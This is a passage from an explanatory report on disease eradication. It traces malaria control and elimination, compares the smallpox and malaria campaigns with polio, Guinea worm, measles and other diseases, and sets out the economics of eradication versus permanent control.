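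They advised against spraying or mass drug treatment in the rural savanna. Instead, they recommended keeping chloroquine in every village and teaching people to take it when they had a fever. This would prevent many deaths but leave the number of infections about the same. It was a much more modest form of control, but a village could keep it up without hundreds of trained staff.

A more recent project in Magude, a district of southern Mozambique, came closer to ending transmission. Staff gave everybody drugs twice a year for two years, then spent a year treating people around newly detected cases. They also sprayed houses every year and distributed insecticide-treated bed nets. *A multiphase program for malaria elimination in southern Mozambique (the Magude project)* reports that infection fell by 84.7 per cent and that surveys found no infected infants under six months after the first round.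 The study had no untreated villages for comparison. Because Magude began with far less malaria than Garki, the results are better evidence about places with moderate transmission than about the savanna.

### Elimination has mostly lasted

Malaria returned to Garki within a year of the treatment ending, but most countries that eliminated the disease have kept it out. *A sticky situation* (Smith, Cohen and colleagues, 2013) found that malaria resurged in 36 of the 49 countries whose programmes had failed to eliminate it, but in only four of the 50 that had succeeded. Two of those four have since eliminated it again.

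Luck in avoiding imported cases cannot explain this. In *The Stability of Malaria Elimination* (2013), Chiyaka and colleagues collected records from 30 countries that had eliminated the disease. Smith and colleagues report that these records showed 249,250 imported cases but only 4,993 caught locally, about one for every 50 imported.

That ratio gives a rough estimate of *R*. An imported case causes *R* local cases on average, those cause *R*² more, and so on. If *R* is below one, the total number of local cases per imported case is *R*/(1 − *R*). Setting this equal to 4,993/249,250 gives an *R* of about 0.02. When malaria was endemic in these countries, *R*0 must have been above one, so the parasite's ability to spread had fallen at least 50-fold. The average of the separate estimates for each country and year is higher, at 0.04, because of a few large outbreaks in countries such as Greece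 and Armenia. About 85 per cent of these estimates were below 0.01.

These figures could be too high, because health services miss many imported cases. They could also be too low for the most vulnerable districts, since most travellers arrive in cities, where malaria spreads poorly.

A country that keeps malaria out can still have local cases. According to *How absolute is zero?*, a single imported case has a more than 20 per cent chance of causing at least one more, even if *R* is only 0.25. The United States had about 1,200 imported cases a year when that article appeared, and a few led to local infections, including three in Virginia in 2002. Such chains of infection usually end by themselves.

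### Why malaria has stayed away

The countries that eliminated malaria had advantages that may have made it easier to keep out. Their average income per person at the time was $7,598, compared with $2,069 in the countries that failed to eliminate it. They also had about three times as many doctors per person, and had had less malaria in 1900. But once Smith and colleagues took account of whether a programme had succeeded, none of these differences significantly predicted a resurgence. Fourteen countries kept malaria out despite being poorer than South Korea, the poorest of the four where it returned. This evidence is limited, because four cases are too few to reveal much about why elimination fails, and the result for income narrowly missed statistical significance.

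Prompt treatment is another explanation. In people without immunity, *P. falciparum* usually causes a fever around the tenth day of infection, but the forms of the parasite that can infect a mosquito take about 12 days to mature. A patient who goes straight to a clinic may therefore be infectious for only a few days, and at a low level, while an untreated person can infect mosquitoes on and off for six to eight months. Where malaria is common, many people have enough immunity to carry the parasite without feeling ill, so they do not seek treatment. After elimination this immunity fades, and new infections become easier to notice.

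Suppose that an untreated person is infectious for 200 days and causes ten new infections, while a treated person is infectious for five days and causes 0.25. The average then depends heavily on how many people get treated:

| Share of new infections treated promptly | New infections per case |
|---|---|
| 30% | 7.1 |
| 90% | 1.2 |
| 95% | 0.7 |

The same district, with the same mosquitoes, could have persistent malaria or none. If malaria is common, many carriers are immune enough to feel well, so they go untreated and the disease persists. If it has been absent for years, nearly everybody who catches it falls ill and gets treatment, so it dies out. Spraying could therefore stop once immunity had faded, but nobody knows how long that takes.

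This would not work where transmission is very intense. If an untreated person caused 60 new infections instead of ten, a treated person would cause 1.5, and malaria would spread even if everybody received treatment. It works less well against *P. vivax*, which becomes infectious to mosquitoes much sooner and can relapse. It also requires clinics that people can reach. By 1963 Ceylon had had relatively little malaria for a decade, so many of its people had probably lost their immunity, yet the disease came back. *Population-level effects of clinical immunity to malaria* calls relying on this effect potentially risky, because people without immunity may become more seriously ill if malaria returns.

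Travel patterns may also protect countries. Smith and colleagues compared maps of malaria transmission with estimates of travel time to the nearest city of more than 100,000 people. In over half of the countries where malaria was still endemic, it could spread more than 100 times as easily in places over four hours from such a city as in the city itself. Visitors from abroad seldom go to these places. Fewer infected travellers also arrive as neighbouring countries eliminate the disease. But the remote districts may still be dangerous, and a low average *R* could hide that until somebody brings the parasite there.

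Finally, lasting social and economic changes can keep people and mosquitoes apart. Window screens and better houses stop mosquitoes biting indoors, and towns replace the pools where many species breed. The historian Margaret Humphreys has argued that mechanised farming in the United States moved poor workers away from the most malarious land. Some of these changes came before elimination and helped cause it. Elimination may also have helped economies grow, although Smith and colleagues say the direct evidence for this is not strong.

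These explanations are compatible, and their importance probably varied between countries. They give good reason to expect that maintaining elimination will take less effort than achieving it in a country with moderate transmission and accessible clinics, but little reason to expect this in a place like Garki. Smith and colleagues think that the parts of Africa with the most intense malaria would need enormous continuing investment in mosquito control even after eliminating the disease.

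Even in favourable places, some work has to continue. DePina, Lima and colleagues (2025), in *Imported malaria in Cabo Verde (2010–2024)*, call imported cases a persistent threat to the islands, which WHO certified as malaria-free in 2024. Cabo Verde's plan relied on surveillance at ports and airports, early diagnosis and the investigation of each case. This work has no end date, but it takes much less effort than spraying every house.

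### Malaria control today

By December 2025 WHO had certified 47 countries and one territory as malaria-free, including Georgia, Suriname and Timor-Leste that year. Elsewhere, control has kept malaria well below its natural level but has not reduced it much recently. There were an estimated 282 million cases and 610,000 deaths in 2024, with about 9 million more cases than in 2023. These were still the latest estimates that WHO officials were using in October 2026. Africa had 94 per cent of the cases and 95 per cent of the deaths, according to allAfrica's *WHO Warns Africa Off Track On Malaria Goals* (2026).

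WHO also estimates that newer tools, including improved nets and vaccines, helped to prevent 170 million cases and 1 million deaths in 2024. Without them, there would have been roughly 450 million cases and 1.6 million deaths. Much therefore depends on continuing the work, although these estimates rest on a model of what would otherwise have happened.

Malaria control is short of money. Governments and donors spent $3.9 billion on malaria in 2024, or 42 per cent of the $9.3 billion that WHO's strategy called for by 2025. Cuts in foreign aid have since forced countries to cancel or postpone most of their planned malaria surveys, which makes it harder to notice when control is failing, as it did in Ceylon. Some parasites have also lost a gene that common rapid tests depend on, so those tests can miss infections.

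Resistance keeps forcing malaria programmes to change their drugs and insecticides. Artemisinin-based drugs became the main treatment after chloroquine and its successor failed. At least eight African countries now have confirmed or suspected partial resistance to artemisinin, meaning the drug clears parasites from the blood more slowly. Researchers have developed a replacement combination without artemisinin, ganaplacide–lumefantrine. Mosquitoes in 48 countries are resistant to pyrethroids, the usual insecticides on bed nets, so health services are introducing nets with a second ingredient. *Anopheles stephensi*, a mosquito that thrives in cities and resists many insecticides, has spread to nine African countries.

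Since 2021, 24 countries have added malaria vaccines to their routine immunisation programmes. Twenty countries also give children preventive drugs during the malaria season. These drugs reached 54 million children in 2024, up from about 200,000 in 2012.

Results still differ sharply between countries. Burkina Faso reported 32 per cent fewer cases and 44 per cent fewer deaths in 2025 than in 2024, according to allAfrica's *Burkina Faso Records Dramatic Drop in Malaria Burden* (2026). In Malawi, reported cases fell from about 2.4 million in the first half of 2025 to 1.8 million in the same months of 2026. AllAfrica's *Malawi Records Sharp Drop in Malaria Cases* (2026) reports that the head of the country's malaria programme credited net distribution and public awareness campaigns. A change over one year may partly reflect the weather, and nets wear out, so neither country can assume its improvement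 will last.

Namibia had more than 122,000 malaria cases and 122 deaths by early September 2026. An outside review found that diagnosis and treatment were still strong but mosquito control had fallen behind. The previous spraying campaign had reached only about 40 per cent of the intended households, compared with the 85 per cent WHO recommends, according to Xinhua's *Malaria kills 122 in Namibia as cases top 122,000* (2026).

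### How long can control last?

Gezira, an irrigated farming region of Sudan, has one of the longest records of malaria control in Africa. Formal control began there in 1935, and by 1970 infection with *P. falciparum* was below 1 per cent. *The spatial-temporal clustering of Plasmodium falciparum infection over eleven years* reports that epidemics then broke out in 1971 and 1974. A project started in 1978 kept malaria under control for ten years, until it lost its funding in 1989. Malaria resurged, with further epidemics in 1993 and 1994. Researchers blame interruptions in funding and mosquitoes' resistance to insecticides.

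Gezira's programme needed money every year, new insecticides whenever the old ones failed, and politicians willing to keep paying when there was little malaria. Meeting all these conditions for decades is difficult even if a failure in any one year is unlikely. If a programme has a 5 per cent chance of a serious lapse each year, its chance of avoiding one for 50 years is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8 per cent. Reducing the yearly risk to 1 per cent raises that chance to about 61 per cent.

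Indefinite control depends heavily on how quickly a country can recover from a lapse. *Resurgent and delayed malaria* reports that malaria in Uganda rebounded rapidly after a successful programme stopped spraying houses, and that spraying worked again once it resumed. A government that keeps trained staff, working surveillance and a supply of effective insecticide can limit a lapse to one or two bad seasons. Otherwise, it has to rebuild them during an epidemic, among people who may have lost much of their immunity.

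## What made smallpox eradicable when malaria was not?

Smallpox was unusually easy to find and stop, and malaria was not. The three Dahlem indicators help to explain why. Dowdle states them more fully:

- an intervention that interrupts transmission;
- a practical test that detects any level of infection that can lead to transmission;
- an agent that needs humans to complete its life cycle, has no other vertebrate reservoir and does not multiply in the environment.

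Smallpox met all three conditions. The four malaria parasites that live only in people and mosquitoes clearly met only the last, since mosquitoes are not vertebrates. The table lists other features that affected the two campaigns, several of them from the comparison in *The Role of Research in Viral Disease Eradication and Elimination Programs* (Breman, de Quadros and colleagues, 2011).

| | Smallpox | Malaria |
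|---|---|---|
| **Dahlem indicators** | | |
| Effective intervention | One dose of a heat-stable vaccine | Wall spraying, which ended transmission in some places but not others |
| Practical detection | A rash that villagers could recognise | A blood test |
| Reservoir outside humans | None | None for the four human parasites; monkeys for *Plasmodium knowlesi* |
| **Other features** | | |
| Silent infection | Rare, and not a source of new cases | Common, and a source of new cases |
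| Dormant stage | None | *P. vivax* in the liver, sometimes for years |
| Immunity after one infection | Practically lifelong | None against reinfection; repeated infections give some protection from illness |
| R0 | Roughly 3.5 to 7 | From just above 1 to about 1,000 at Garki |
| Resistance to the main tools | None | To DDT by 1951 and to chloroquine by 1960 |

### What the differences meant in the field

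Smallpox was so visible that a child could report it. In *Lessons from the eradication of smallpox*, Henderson recalls that one worker in Indonesia could list the outbreaks over a wide area by going from school to school with a picture of the rash. Children between 8 and 12 knew which houses had the disease. Searching for the last malaria cases, by contrast, meant taking blood from people who felt well.

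Even a perfect blood survey would have missed *P. vivax* infections dormant in the liver, and the usual malaria treatments do not kill the parasite there. According to Breman and colleagues, the only drug that did in 2011 was primaquine, which can destroy the red blood cells of people with a particular inherited enzyme deficiency. A health service could not safely give it to everyone without first testing for the deficiency.

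Smallpox vaccination gave lasting immunity, so interruptions did much less damage to smallpox campaigns than to malaria campaigns. Suppose 90 per cent of a population is immune, R0 is 5, and newborn children replace 4 per cent of the population each year. If vaccination stops, immunity takes about three years to fall below the threshold of 80 per cent. Insecticide sprayed on a wall wears off within months, leaving the people in the house as exposed as before. A country could usually resume vaccination where it had stopped after missing a year, whereas missing a year of spraying might mean starting again.

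The difference in R0 matters most where malaria is worst. An R0 of 1,000 requires 99.9 per cent of people to be immune (1 − 1/R0) before transmission declines. No public health measure of the 1950s reached that share of a rural population.

### Why smallpox never became resistant to the vaccine

Microbes often evolve resistance to a new drug within a few years. Six years after penicillin was introduced, most samples of the bacterium *Staphylococcus aureus* in British hospitals were resistant to it. People used smallpox vaccine for more than 175 years, yet no strain emerged that could spread between vaccinated people. In *Why does drug resistance readily evolve but vaccine resistance does not?*, Kennedy and Read (2017) attribute the difference to when vaccines act and how many parts of the microbe they target.

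Doctors usually give drugs to people who are already ill, when their bodies contain huge numbers of microbes. Suppose that one microbe in 100 million carries a mutation that lets it survive the drug. A patient with a trillion microbes already has about 10,000 resistant ones when treatment begins. Vaccination prepares the immune system before the microbe arrives. If the immune system then stops the infection at 10,000 microbes, the chance that any are resistant is about one in 10,000. These figures are invented, but experiments with vaccines have found large reductions in the number of microbes. Measles vaccine cut the amount of virus in monkeys at least a thousandfold.

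Drugs also tend to attack a single process in the microbe, so one mutation may be enough to defeat them. A vaccine trains the body to attack many sites at once. After a tetanus booster, for example, a healthy person has about 100 different antibodies against the toxin. If a microbe needs a separate mutation to escape each of two attacks, and each mutation occurs in one microbe in 100 million, only one in 10 million billion has both. Antibodies also differ from person to person, so a variant that escapes one person's defences may not escape the next person's.

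Laboratory work supports this second point. Measles and polio viruses readily escape a single type of antibody in a test tube, yet neither has evolved past its vaccine. Both viruses can evidently mutate, so the variety of the immune response is a better explanation than an inability to mutate. The experiments did not involve smallpox, but its vaccine also produced a broad response and usually stopped the virus from spreading.

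Chloroquine had neither advantage. Patients took it when they already carried huge numbers of parasites, and it was a single chemical. Kennedy and Read do not discuss DDT, which acts on mosquitoes rather than microbes, but their argument about targets applies to it too. DDT kills mainly through one part of the insect's nervous system, so a change in a single gene can protect a mosquito.

Pathogens can evolve resistance to vaccines. Vaccines against Marek's disease, a viral disease of chickens, kept birds healthy but did not stop them from catching the virus and passing it on. The virus multiplied in vaccinated flocks and evolved to overcome two generations of vaccine. An experimental malaria vaccine in mice also became less effective as the parasite evolved. The smallpox vaccine therefore protected the campaign from resistance by blocking transmission, and a malaria vaccine that only reduced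 illness might not stay effective as long.

### Infections that are hard to see

Yaws, a bacterial infection that disfigures the skin, seemed a good candidate for eradication in the 1950s because it passes from person to person and a single injection of long-acting penicillin cures it. According to Henderson's *Eradication*, health workers examined about 160 million people in 46 countries and treated 50 million. For the first ten years, nobody systematically tracked transmission. When researchers finally tested blood samples, they found far more infections without symptoms than anyone had expected. Treating people with visible sores could not end transmission. The campaign gradually ended around 1970, and yaws still exists.

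Polio presents the same difficulty on a larger scale. Breman and colleagues estimate that about 150 infections cause no paralysis for each one that does. At that rate, an outbreak of 100 infections has about an even chance of paralysing nobody, and an outbreak of 300 has about a 13 per cent chance. Poliovirus once circulated undetected in Sudan for as long as five years.

The polio campaign, which began in 1988 with a target date of 2000, has also had trouble with its main tool, an oral vaccine that is cheap and easy to give but needs refrigeration and several doses. In parts of India, where other gut infections interfered with the vaccine, children needed six or seven doses, and some received more than 20 before the country stopped transmission, according to *Towards the endgame and beyond*.

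The oral polio vaccine contains live, weakened virus, which can occasionally regain the ability to paralyse. For every one to three million people vaccinated, it paralyses one vaccinated person or close contact. The altered virus can also spread where many people lack immunity. It caused 21 cases on the Caribbean island of Hispaniola in 2000, and 278 in Nigeria between 2005 and 2009. None of the Dahlem indicators covers the problem of a vaccine causing the disease it is used to eradicate.

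The campaign against polio has made progress despite silent infection. Wild poliovirus type 2, one of three types, has been absent since 1999, and by 2019 only Afghanistan and Pakistan still reported any wild poliovirus. But the campaign is now 26 years past its original deadline. In June 2026 CIDRAP's *Quick takes* reported polio in three countries.

### Infections that animals carry

Yellow fever has an effective vaccine, but the virus also lives in forest monkeys. Vaccinating every person would protect people without removing the virus, and a child born afterwards could catch it from a mosquito that had bitten a monkey. In 1988, *Lessons and Benefits*, a chapter of *Smallpox and Its Eradication*, described the prospects for eradicating such diseases as nil with the technology of the time. Yellow fever still circulates among monkeys in 2026, and nobody has a practical way to vaccinate them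 all.

The malaria parasite *P. knowlesi* could create a similar problem. It lives mainly in monkeys in South-East Asia, but mosquitoes also pass it to people. Breman and colleagues are concerned that human infections could increase in some places as *P. falciparum* disappears. A campaign could then remove all four strictly human parasites and still leave people needing treatment for malaria. Whether that would count as eradication depends on whether WHO's definition includes *P. knowlesi* among the "human malaria parasites".

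Guinea worm disease is the hardest of these cases to classify. People catch it by drinking water that contains tiny crustaceans carrying the worm's larvae. About a year later, a worm up to a metre long emerges through the skin. If the patient puts the wound in a pond, the worm releases new larvae. There is no vaccine or curative drug. Health workers instead keep patients out of ponds, treat the ponds to kill the larvae, and teach people to filter their water.

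These simple measures have almost ended the disease in people. Human cases fell from an estimated 3.5 million a year in 21 countries in 1986 to ten in 2025, according to the Carter Center's *10 Guinea Worm Cases Reported Last Year, Lowest on Record*. The Center, a non-profit founded by former US president Jimmy Carter and his wife Rosalynn, leads the campaign.

Guinea worm would have seemed to meet the third Dahlem indicator in 1997, but transmission in dogs has complicated the campaign since 2012. Chad believed it had stopped transmission in 1999 (Carter Center, *Chad*), but new cases appeared more than a decade later. Cameroon eliminated the human disease in 1997, and WHO certified it free of the disease in 2007. The worm then came back from Chad. In 2025 Cameroon reported no human cases, but it reported infections in 418 dogs and 27 cats, nearly two-thirds of the world's 694 human and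 animal infections that year (Carter Center, 2026).

*Progress Toward Eradication of Dracunculiasis (Guinea Worm Disease)*, by Hopkins, Weiss and colleagues, reported 664 animal infections worldwide for 2024. The total rose to 684 in 2025, even as human cases fell from 15 to 10. Counting only people would make eradication look closer than it is. Still, the campaign can reach some of these animals. Chad has reduced infections in dogs by 92 per cent since 2020, and Ethiopia has reduced infections in baboons by 76 per cent, according to the Carter Center's *Guinea Worm Wrap-Up #327* (2026).

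People have overcome infection in wild animals at least twice. Rinderpest, a viral infection that devastated cattle herds, is the only disease besides smallpox that has been eradicated. Late in the campaign, veterinarians found mild forms of the virus circulating in wildlife, but they still ended transmission by giving livestock a heat-stable vaccine and enlisting herders who knew where outbreaks were. In western Europe, health authorities eliminated rabies from foxes with an oral vaccine. A vaccination zone about 100 kilometres wide protects the region from neighbouring countries where foxes still carry the virus.

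### Which indicators predict success?

Measles is hard to eradicate, even though it seems to pass every Dahlem test. It infects only humans, almost everyone who catches it falls visibly ill, and one dose of vaccine gives lasting protection to 90 to 95 per cent of recipients. But it spreads so easily that more than 90 per cent of people must be immune to stop transmission. If the vaccine works in 90 per cent of recipients, even vaccinating everybody would not quite be enough, and infants cannot benefit from it until they are six to twelve months old. The Americas interrupted their own transmission by 2003 through repeated vaccination campaigns, but in June 2026 CIDRAP reported that the elimination status of the United States was in doubt.

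The table compares the cases. For rinderpest, "other hosts" means hosts other than livestock; for the rest, it means hosts other than people.

| Disease | Tool that can end transmission | Infection easy to find | Other hosts | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallpox | Yes | Yes | None | Eradicated |
| Rinderpest | Yes | Mostly | Wildlife | Eradicated |
| Guinea worm | Yes | In people | Dogs, cats, baboons | Ten human cases in 2025 |
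| Polio | Yes, with several doses | No | None | Still spreading |
| Measles | Yes, at very high coverage | Yes | None | Still spreading |
| Yaws | Yes, if workers find the cases | No | None known to the campaign | Still spreading |
| Yellow fever | In people | Not always | Monkeys | Still spreading |
| Malaria (four human parasites) | In some places | No | None | About 282 million cases of all malaria in 2024 |

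Easy detection best fits the record of eradication campaigns. Both eradicated diseases were easy to detect, at least in their main hosts, and Guinea worm is easy to detect in people. The three diseases with many infections without symptoms and no other known host (polio, yaws and malaria) have all persisted despite campaigns to eradicate them. Measles shows that easy detection is not enough when a virus spreads fast. Two successes are too few to establish a rule, but the pattern makes sense because staff who can detect infections can also tell where their methods are failing.

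The animal indicator has exceptions. Dowdle writes that an independent reservoir is "not an absolute barrier" if an effective tool can reach it. Foxes eat bait that contains vaccine, and owners can keep dogs away from ponds, but monkeys spread through a forest are much harder to reach. A lack of known animal infections can also mislead, as it did with Guinea worm, because people may not have looked in the right species.

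An effective intervention is the least useful indicator unless planners specify where it has to work. DDT's success in Greece and Sardinia was poor evidence that it would work in tropical Africa. Henderson argues that nobody should launch a worldwide campaign without large pilot programmes in the critical areas. He believes that neither the malaria campaign nor the yaws campaign would have gone ahead if they had run such pilots first. For malaria, a critical area would have been somewhere like Garki, where researchers began their trial only in the year the Assembly abandoned the original strategy.

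### How the smallpox managers worked

The smallpox campaign departed from the malaria campaign's model partly by choice and partly because it had little money. According to Henderson, each country's separate malaria service was supposed to have its own pay scales and a director who reported to the head of government. The malaria manual prescribed identical job descriptions in every country, and even which charts to hang on each office wall. Smallpox had only about $2.4 million a year from WHO's budget, so it had to work through existing health services. Its staff found that most countries had plenty of underused health workers, who generally performed well once trained and supervised.

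WHO gave the national smallpox programmes a common aim of zero cases, and recommended vaccination together with surveillance and containment. It left the methods largely to each country, and Nájera and colleagues describe the approach as setting out principles and illustrative methods rather than directives. Teams could choose how to search, but following instructions was not enough to count as success, because their results had to meet common standards. From 1974 the programme aimed to find 75 per cent of outbreaks within two weeks of the first patient falling ill, and to begin containing each one within 48 hours of its discovery.

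Research continued throughout the campaign, although Henderson says senior WHO officials opposed it because they thought the campaign needed only better management. Field studies showed that vaccination protected people for much longer than the textbooks said, so teams could spend less time revaccinating. Other studies found no animal reservoir and showed that monkeypox, a related virus, did not then spread easily among people. When the last cases appeared, Dutch and Indonesian researchers were finishing tests of a new vaccine in case the old one proved inadequate.

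Cohen reports that WHO staff sometimes gained this flexibility by getting around institutional rules and using informal contacts to respond quickly. The campaign's success is therefore evidence for giving capable field staff freedom, more than for WHO's normal way of working.

The smallpox campaign's own history is the best evidence that organisation mattered. The virus did not change in 1967, and manufacturers already knew how to make heat-stable vaccine. From 1959 to 1966 WHO had no more than five or six medical officers working specifically on smallpox, and progress was slow. It had 50 staff on the programme in 1967 and eventually more than 100. With more money, better vaccine and a system for finding outbreaks, the campaign finished in less than 11 years.

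Smallpox's favourable biology made up for some organisational weaknesses. Henderson notes that Kenya, Uganda, Tanzania and Malawi eliminated smallpox with good vaccine before they had established surveillance and containment. No comparable group of African countries eliminated malaria by spraying alone.

### How close smallpox came to surviving

In 1966 the World Health Assembly approved the budget for the intensified smallpox programme with 60 votes, two more than it needed. UNICEF, which had supported the malaria campaign, refused to contribute to another eradication effort. From 1967 to 1973, cash donations to WHO for smallpox totalled $79,500, although governments also gave vaccine and other help.

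The campaign suffered several reversals around 1972. Smallpox returned to Bangladesh, and travellers from South Africa brought the virus to Botswana, where it caused an epidemic. WHO also learned for certain that smallpox had become endemic again in Iran in 1970 and in Iraq in 1971. Special campaigns cleared all these countries except Bangladesh by late 1973. *Lessons and Benefits* concludes that the gap between success and failure was narrow in several national programmes, and that unpredictable political events often decided the outcome. Henderson went further in 2013 and said that any of a number of obstacles could almost certainly have blocked eradication.

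Henderson had spent 11 years on the campaign and may have been inclined to stress its difficulty, but the votes, budgets and outbreaks support his account. Yet it was mainly money and political support that the campaign nearly lost. If civil war had spread smallpox through Bangladesh again in 1975, the vaccine would still have worked, survivors would still have been immune, and the virus would still have had no animal hosts. A later campaign could have finished the job, but it might have found nobody to pay for it, since many donors had already refused to support smallpox eradication after seeing malaria eradication fail.

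### Could better management have eradicated malaria?

The malaria campaign had an international staff of at least 500 and spent more than $2.5 billion between 1957 and 1975, according to Henderson, compared with about $300 million for smallpox between 1967 and 1979. A lack of resources hurt many national programmes, but it cannot by itself explain why smallpox was eradicated and malaria was not.

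Better management would have helped. Ceylon could have kept enough spraying teams to respond when cases rose, and more countries could have adapted their methods to local mosquitoes. China adapted its methods and eliminated malaria from most of its territory, with thorough case-finding by local health services. Nájera and colleagues quote a description of China's approach as "in sensible semi-defiance of WHO dictates". Breman and colleagues argue that a strong research programme would have helped the campaign respond to resistance.

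None of this would have been enough in the African savanna, where even the well-run and well-funded Garki trial failed to end transmission. Supervisors could find missed houses and remove incompetent staff, but mosquitoes that rested outdoors still avoided the insecticide sprayed on indoor walls.

Continued research might have produced better tools sooner, but support for malaria research shrank quickly after the campaign began and recovered only when drug resistance became a problem for American soldiers in Vietnam. Even with the nets, drugs and vaccines that researchers have developed since, malaria remains common. In 2020 a WHO advisory group on eradication concluded that it was not achievable in the near future, according to *Some lessons for malaria from the Global Polio Eradication Initiative*. Better use of DDT and chloroquine almost certainly would not have eradicated malaria, since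 half a century of further invention has not done so. A well-run campaign could have eliminated malaria from more countries and kept it out, while building up control in Africa from the start instead of leaving most of the continent until later.

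## When is eradication a better choice than permanent control?

Eradication can be technically possible and still be a poor investment. Control costs money every year and leaves some people ill, but each year's spending brings benefits soon. An eradication campaign requires heavy spending for years and brings its full return only if the infection reaches zero everywhere. In *Eradication versus control* (2004), the economist Scott Barrett treats eradication as an investment whose return, which he calls a dividend, is the vaccinations that future generations will not need and the infections they will not catch.

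### The break-even chance

Suppose that controlling a disease, together with the illness that remains, costs the world $300 million a year, and that an attempt at eradication would cost $3 billion. Economists count future savings at less than their face value, because money available now can earn a return. At a discount rate of 3 per cent, $103 next year is worth $100 today. On that basis, saving $300 million every year for ever is worth:

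$300 million / 0.03 = $10 billion

If the attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and failure does no harm beyond wasting the money, the expected benefit is *p* × $10 billion. This exceeds the $3 billion cost when *p* is above 30 per cent.

At a discount rate of 10 per cent, the same savings are worth only $3 billion, so even a campaign certain to succeed would only break even. A government with urgent needs has good reason to use a high rate. Miller and colleagues quote Brilliant's account of India's health planners, who faced emergencies and competing demands and were little motivated by the prospect of one day having an extra $3 million a year for other health problems. Two governments could agree on every forecast about a disease and still reasonably disagree about whether to eradicate it, because they discount future savings at different rates.

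The table shows how the result changes when the assumptions are varied one at a time. It uses the 3 per cent rate and treats the $3 billion as the campaign's cost in today's money.

| Change to the example | Break-even chance of success |
|---|---|
| None | 30% |
| Surveillance still costs $50 million a year after eradication | 36% |
| The savings begin after 10 years | 40% |
| A failed attempt does a further $2 billion of damage | 42% |
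| The yearly loss would have shrunk by 2 per cent a year anyway | 50% |
| The savings begin after 20 years | 54% |
| The $3 billion would have bought $6 billion worth of health elsewhere | 60% |

As Barrett points out, the money a campaign has already spent should not affect the decision to continue. If our campaign has spent its $3 billion and needs another $1 billion, continuing is worthwhile as long as the chance of success is above 10 per cent. This reasoning is correct, but it can keep a failing campaign going for decades, because the remaining cost always looks small compared with the benefit of eradication. Managers can guard against this by lowering their estimate of the chance of success whenever they miss a deadline.

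The disagreement over whether to keep trying to eradicate polio was largely about how likely the campaign was to succeed. According to Miller and colleagues, the first global cost-benefit analysis, from 1996, assumed that the world would eradicate polio in 2005 and then stop vaccinating. It projected that the campaign would break even by 2007. The campaign had cost more than $3 billion by 2004 and, according to *Towards the endgame and beyond*, more than $9 billion by 2013. Polio is still spreading. When critics suggested switching to control, *Eradication versus control for poliomyelitis* (2007) replied that eradication was likely to bring large health and financial benefits, "provided we finish the job".

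Miller and colleagues also object that early studies of polio compared eradication with a world without vaccination. Since nobody was proposing to stop vaccinating, the studies should have compared eradication with the best available control programme.

### Why almost eradicating a disease is poor value

Barrett and Hoel (2007) found in *Optimal disease eradication* that if eradication is feasible, the best policy is either to vaccinate relatively few people or to eradicate the disease, and never to maintain a high rate of vaccination forever.

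A disease with an R0 of 5 dies out once more than 80 per cent of people are immune. If the world keeps immunity at 79 per cent, it pays almost as much each year as it would to stop transmission, but still has the disease. Raising immunity by a few points for long enough would end both the disease and the expense. Barrett concludes that the best candidates for eradication are diseases that rich countries have already eliminated at home, because those countries are paying for a high level of control indefinitely.

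Barrett and Hoel's argument depends on how fast costs rise as cases become rare. *Optimal control prevents itself from eradicating stochastic disease epidemics* uses a model in which treating each host costs the same amount. It notes that the most obvious alternative, a cost that depends on the share of infected hosts removed, would effectively rule out eradication. Planners therefore need evidence about the cost of the final stage before they can rely on the argument.

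In *Global Disease Eradication* (2003), Barrett also found that a higher R0 can strengthen the economic case for eradication, because a more infectious disease does more damage if it is only controlled. Epidemiologists, by contrast, usually prefer to target diseases with a low R0 because fewer people need to be immune. But Barrett's model assumes a perfect vaccine that costs the same for every person. These assumptions are least realistic where R0 is high and a campaign has to reach nearly everybody.

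A new disease may be worth eradicating while few people have it, but not once it is established and a campaign would have to vaccinate far more people. Barrett used this argument to support acting quickly against SARS, a severe respiratory disease that began to spread internationally in 2003.

### How much smallpox eradication saved

The published figures for smallpox eradication are exceptionally favourable. Miller and colleagues, adapting estimates from the campaign's official history, put the benefits at $1,070 million a year for developing countries and $350 million for industrial ones. Developing countries gained mainly by avoiding illness and death, and industrial countries by no longer having to vaccinate.

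Eradicating smallpox saved the United States about $150 million a year. Of this, $93 million was the direct cost of vaccination, $42 million was work missed because of vaccination and reactions to it, and most of the rest was the cost of checking international traffic. Vaccination also killed nine Americans in 1968, according to the Center for Global Development, although the country no longer had smallpox of its own.

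Estimates of the benefit-cost ratio of smallpox eradication range from about 90:1 to 483:1, mostly because they count different costs. At a discount rate of 3 per cent, savings of $1.42 billion a year are worth about $47 billion. Dividing that by the $98 million from international donors gives 483:1, while dividing it by the full $298 million, which includes spending by the affected countries, gives 159:1. *Global Disease Eradication* gives the lowest ratio, which is about what the full cost and a discount rate of 5 per cent would produce. The full cost is the better basis for judging whether the world gained, because the affected countries' spending was also a cost to the world.

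If we count the full cost, smallpox eradication was worth attempting as long as its chance of success was above about 0.6 per cent. The savings estimate is rough because it extrapolates from India and the United States to the rest of the world, and estimates for India alone range from $722 million a year to $150 million or less. But even if the worldwide savings were a tenth of the published figure, the break-even chance would be only about 6 per cent. The campaign could therefore have been worth attempting even if the pessimists of 1966 were right that it would probably fail.

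Few diseases offer such a large margin. For river blindness, a parasitic worm disease, *Financial and Economic Costs of the Elimination and Eradication of Onchocerciasis* estimates the economic cost in Africa from 2013 to 2045 at $3.7 billion under control and $2.1 billion under eradication. These figures consist of donated drugs and volunteers' unpaid time. The financial costs are about a sixth as large under control and a third as large under eradication, which implies roughly $0.6 billion and $0.7 billion. Eradication would therefore save a drug company and village volunteers a great deal, but the organisations that pay the financial costs might save nothing over that period.

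### Why the last cases cost most

The cost of each remaining case rises because much of a campaign's work does not shrink with the disease. *The cost-effectiveness of an eradication programme in the end game* (Fitzpatrick, Sankara and colleagues, 2017) reports that the world had only 25 cases of Guinea worm disease in 2016, but the campaign still had to continue its work and prepare for WHO to certify every country as free of the disease. Its cost per case was higher than ever before.

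The people whom earlier rounds missed, including migrants, homeless people and those in remote areas, are also the most expensive to reach. Surveillance must also become more sensitive, which produces more false alarms. Miller and colleagues note that laboratories tested thousands of skin samples to confirm the end of smallpox, and were testing tens of thousands of stool samples for polio.

The danger of a large outbreak can grow while cases are rare. If vaccination is incomplete, each year's births add people without immunity, and few of them gain it through infection. Parents also see less reason to vaccinate. *Towards the endgame and beyond* cites Mongolia in 2001 and Burkina Faso in 2009, where huge measles outbreaks followed periods of low incidence. A campaign that relaxes near the end may have to repeat some of its most expensive work.

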